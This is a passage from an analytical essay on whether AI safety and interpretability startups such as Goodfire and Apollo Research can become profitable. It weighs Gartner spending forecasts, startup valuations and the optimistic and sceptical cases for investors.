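On that last measure, Ho's guess was nearly right. But $64 billion looks too low for everything companies pay to use AI, because Anthropic's annualised revenue alone passed $65 billion in July. Annualised revenue differs from calendar-year revenue, and Gartner may count some sales to businesses as software. Still, a share of about 2.5% is probably more realistic, half the lowest figure in Ho's range.

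Ho wrote that this spending would grow over the coming decade, so he may yet be right. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) reports that Gartner expects spending on securing AI to reach $16.4 billion in 2030, with another $3.9 billion for tools that observe and govern AI. That would be ten times the 2025 level. In the same forecast, however, companies spend about $66 on software with built-in or independent agents for every $1 on securing AI, or about 1.5%, which is still well below Ho's guess.

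Some much larger forecasts mostly count other things. Gartner forecasts $51.3 billion in AI cybersecurity spending in 2026, or 2% of all AI spending, but about 94% of that $51.3 billion is for security tools that use AI, such as assistants that help analysts investigate attacks. AI's contribution to cloud spending should reach about $150 billion by 2028, and Zabelin estimates that this growth could create $15–18 billion in extra demand for security. That would be 10–12% of the contribution, more than Ho expected. But the estimate covers protection for all AI-enabled infrastructure, and established cloud security vendors already sell much of that protection.

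Even forecasts from the same firm can differ widely. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put spending on AI governance at $492 million for the year. By August, Gartner's figure for governance platforms was $275 million. The February figure may include more kinds of product, but a startup that based its sales plan on it could have expected nearly twice as much demand as in the later forecast.

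#### The part open to startups

Gartner's August forecast also says where startups are entering the market:

| Type of product | 2026 | 2027 | Who is likely to do well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security for AI applications | $508 million | $851 million | Many startups are entering |
| Control of employees' AI use | $433 million | $749 million | Many startups are entering |
| Governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million | Large vendors should keep their lead |
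| Gateways for AI traffic | $251 million | $429 million | Large vendors should keep their lead |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million | Gartner doesn't say |

The two product markets that startups are entering should bring in $1.6 billion in 2027. If startups won half of that and ten firms shared it equally, each would earn $80 million, which is what the hypothetical software firm needs to break even. The actual split would be much less equal, so a few firms could become profitable while most lost money. Gartner also expects large security companies to buy many of these startups.

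Goodfire would find it much harder to earn a tenfold return for its February investors from this market. If it were valued at ten times revenue, it would need revenue of $1.25 billion a year, which is 78% of what Gartner expects companies to spend on those two types of product in 2027. That is also 7.6% of the 2030 forecast for securing AI as a whole, a large share for one company competing with Palo Alto and other big vendors. A threefold return would take 2.3% of that 2030 market, which seems possible if the forecast is right.

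Interpretability firms could also earn money outside the security market. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects spending on specialised models, including language models built for one field, to grow 210% in 2026, which implies spending of about $6 billion that year. If customers spent another 1% of that on understanding and debugging the models, all interpretability firms together would earn about $60 million. The 1% is a guess, because nobody has published a measurement of what companies spend on this. Gartner's category may also leave out the genome and other scientific models that Goodfire works on.

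### Profits and failures so far

Goodfire, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and Guide Labs have not published profits or recurring revenue figures. Irregular's "millions" in annual revenue came largely from the kind of laboratory work an independent firm would have to do without. Arena and Alice have revenue figures near $100 million, but their businesses differ from safety research, and neither figure shows whether the company is profitable.

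Prompt Security offers one of the few clues about profitability. It was probably losing money when SentinelOne bought it, even though it was already selling a fairly simple security product to ordinary companies and didn't have to pay for basic interpretability research. The firm was young and growing, so this doesn't prove that it could never have made a profit.

Few AI companies make a profit. Rolfes described Anthropic's positive adjusted operating income in 2026 as "unprecedented for an AI company", and adjusted income leaves out some costs. Anthropic could also spread its research costs over more than $11.5 billion of revenue in the second quarter. A safety startup with revenue of $80 million a year can't expect the same economies of scale.

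Failed companies often close quietly or sell their staff and technology for an undisclosed sum, so the lack of well-known bankruptcies is weak evidence of how many safety startups have failed. Changes of business are easier to see: Goodfire has moved from Ember to research projects and Silico, and Apollo from grant-funded evaluations to Watcher. Neither change was a failure, but companies rarely need to look for a new product so soon if the first one sells well.

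#### The new research laboratories

*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports a wider count that *The Economist* published in 2026. The magazine found 29 research laboratories founded over two years, which together had raised $23 billion. At most ten of them (less than 35%) had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code.

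In a broader count, the venture firm Leonis Capital found 119 such laboratories, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Most had no revenue, according to *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance that includes a translation of the firm's report.

Both counts include laboratories that spend heavily on training their own models, whereas Goodfire mostly studies models that others have trained. The laboratories in each count raised an average of about $790 million, nearly four times Goodfire's total, though a few very well-funded ones pull the averages up. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion. It has chosen not to have a commercial product, saying its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Goodfire and Apollo are ahead of most of these laboratories because they already sell products, but a product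 can be on sale for years without making a profit.

How investors value the laboratories is more relevant to Goodfire. Leonis compares the laboratories with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they have anything to sell. A biotechnology company usually raises money in stages, as its drug passes laboratory tests and then successive clinical trials. Investors in AI research have no such agreed tests. Leonis found that they look at a company's founders and hires, and that strong demand for shares in one round can become a reason to charge more per share in the next.

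Goodfire's February valuation could partly reflect the same habits. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's interpretability team, and its investors stress the quality of its researchers. Paying for good researchers is sensible when investing in a research company, but it makes a high valuation weak evidence of strong sales.

### The optimistic case

An investor who expects Goodfire or a similar firm to earn a high return without frontier contracts has to believe five things:

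1. **More companies will train or adapt their own models.** The evidence for this is good. Gartner expects specialised models to double their share of spending on models, from 12.2% to 24.3% by 2030. Companies that host models are also growing quickly. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures told Newcomer that many of them had multiplied their revenue in the first half of 2026, starting from at least $100 million. Das has an interest in this, since Menlo led Goodfire's 2025 round.
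2. **These companies will pay to see inside their models.** Rakuten's use of probes is the best example. Glein, Tu and Sirenko, in *Goodfire*, an explanation of why DFJ Growth invested, add that Goodfire has helped to adjust models in financial services. They don't name the customer or say what it paid. They compare interpretability to gene sequencing and editing, which turned biology into something more like engineering.
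3. **Customers will keep paying.** Security spending has grown about three times as fast as the world economy over the past 20 years, according to Zabelin, and recessions have had little effect on it. This is encouraging for monitors. Debugging tools are less like security software, and Silico is too new to show whether customers renew.
4. **The service will become cheaper to supply.** Silico's agents can replace some of the researchers' work, and tokens keep getting cheaper. But Goodfire also hopes to lower Silico's price, so the margin might not rise much.
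5. **Someone will pay a high price for the company.** NEA argues that large companies are paying well for specialised AI technology that they can't build quickly enough themselves. Its example is SAP, the German business software company, which committed more than €1 billion when it bought Prior Labs in May 2026. Prior Labs makes models for data in tables, and SAP already had its own AI researchers.

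If an investor thinks each of these is 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. Suppose Goodfire returns ten times the February investors' money if all five are true and half of it if not. The average result is 2.1 times their money, or about 11% a year over seven years. The investment could therefore be reasonable even though it would probably lose money. But at 60% each, the chance falls to about 8% and the average return to 3% a year.

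The five aren't really independent. For example, if more companies adapt their own models, more will probably want tools to debug those models. This dependence would raise the chance of success, but one wrong assumption could also undermine several parts of the case.

### The sceptical case

Even if AI will need much more monitoring, startups may not earn most of the money spent on it. Zabelin expects companies to keep moving their security budgets to large vendors, because managing dozens of separate tools is slow and expensive. Palo Alto's fast growth with Prisma AIRS is the best evidence for this view, since many Prisma AIRS customers already bought other Palo Alto products.

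The sceptic also doubts that most buyers need interpretability. The best evidence for this is Goodfire's own work for Rakuten, in which an ordinary text classifier did at least as well as the probes. Probes are more likely to help with reward hacking, but that problem mainly concerns companies that train models.

The research may also not be good enough. Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority of new AI research laboratories to produce something only slightly better than the alternatives, and he thinks a slight improvement won't matter. He may be too harsh on safety firms, because a monitor that is somewhat cheaper or raises fewer false alarms can save a customer money immediately, while a company selling a new general model has to persuade customers to leave OpenAI or Anthropic. His argument applies better to Goodfire's hopes for scientific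 discovery and new ways of training models, because those are what could justify a price of $12.5 billion.

If the products don't sell, investors may hope that a larger company will buy the firm for its researchers. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies, says that such deals have usually been bad for early investors, but that limiting losses matters more now that funding rounds are very large. If Goodfire's investors have the usual right to be repaid first, a sale for about $209 million could return all their money. None would make a profit at that price, and the founders and employees might receive nothing for their shares. The researchers could also leave for better-paid jobs before any sale, and then a buyer would have little reason to pay even that much.

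The strongest argument for scepticism is that sales to deployers and research institutes might support only a company worth several hundred million dollars, like the security startups that larger vendors bought in 2025, rather than Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation. The only reported offer or suggestion far above that figure came from OpenAI, a frontier laboratory. Goodfire's managers knew their sales figures and still preferred to stay independent, which gives some reason for optimism. But they expected to sell to several AI developers, so their confidence may have depended on customers that a firm independent of those developers would not have.

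Goodfire's future revenue alone may not show whether a safety or interpretability startup can become profitable. Goodfire and Apollo both began paid work inside OpenAI in November 2026, as thezvi describes. If Goodfire announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue next year, investors would still need to know how much of it came from OpenAI and other laboratories, and how much it cost to earn.
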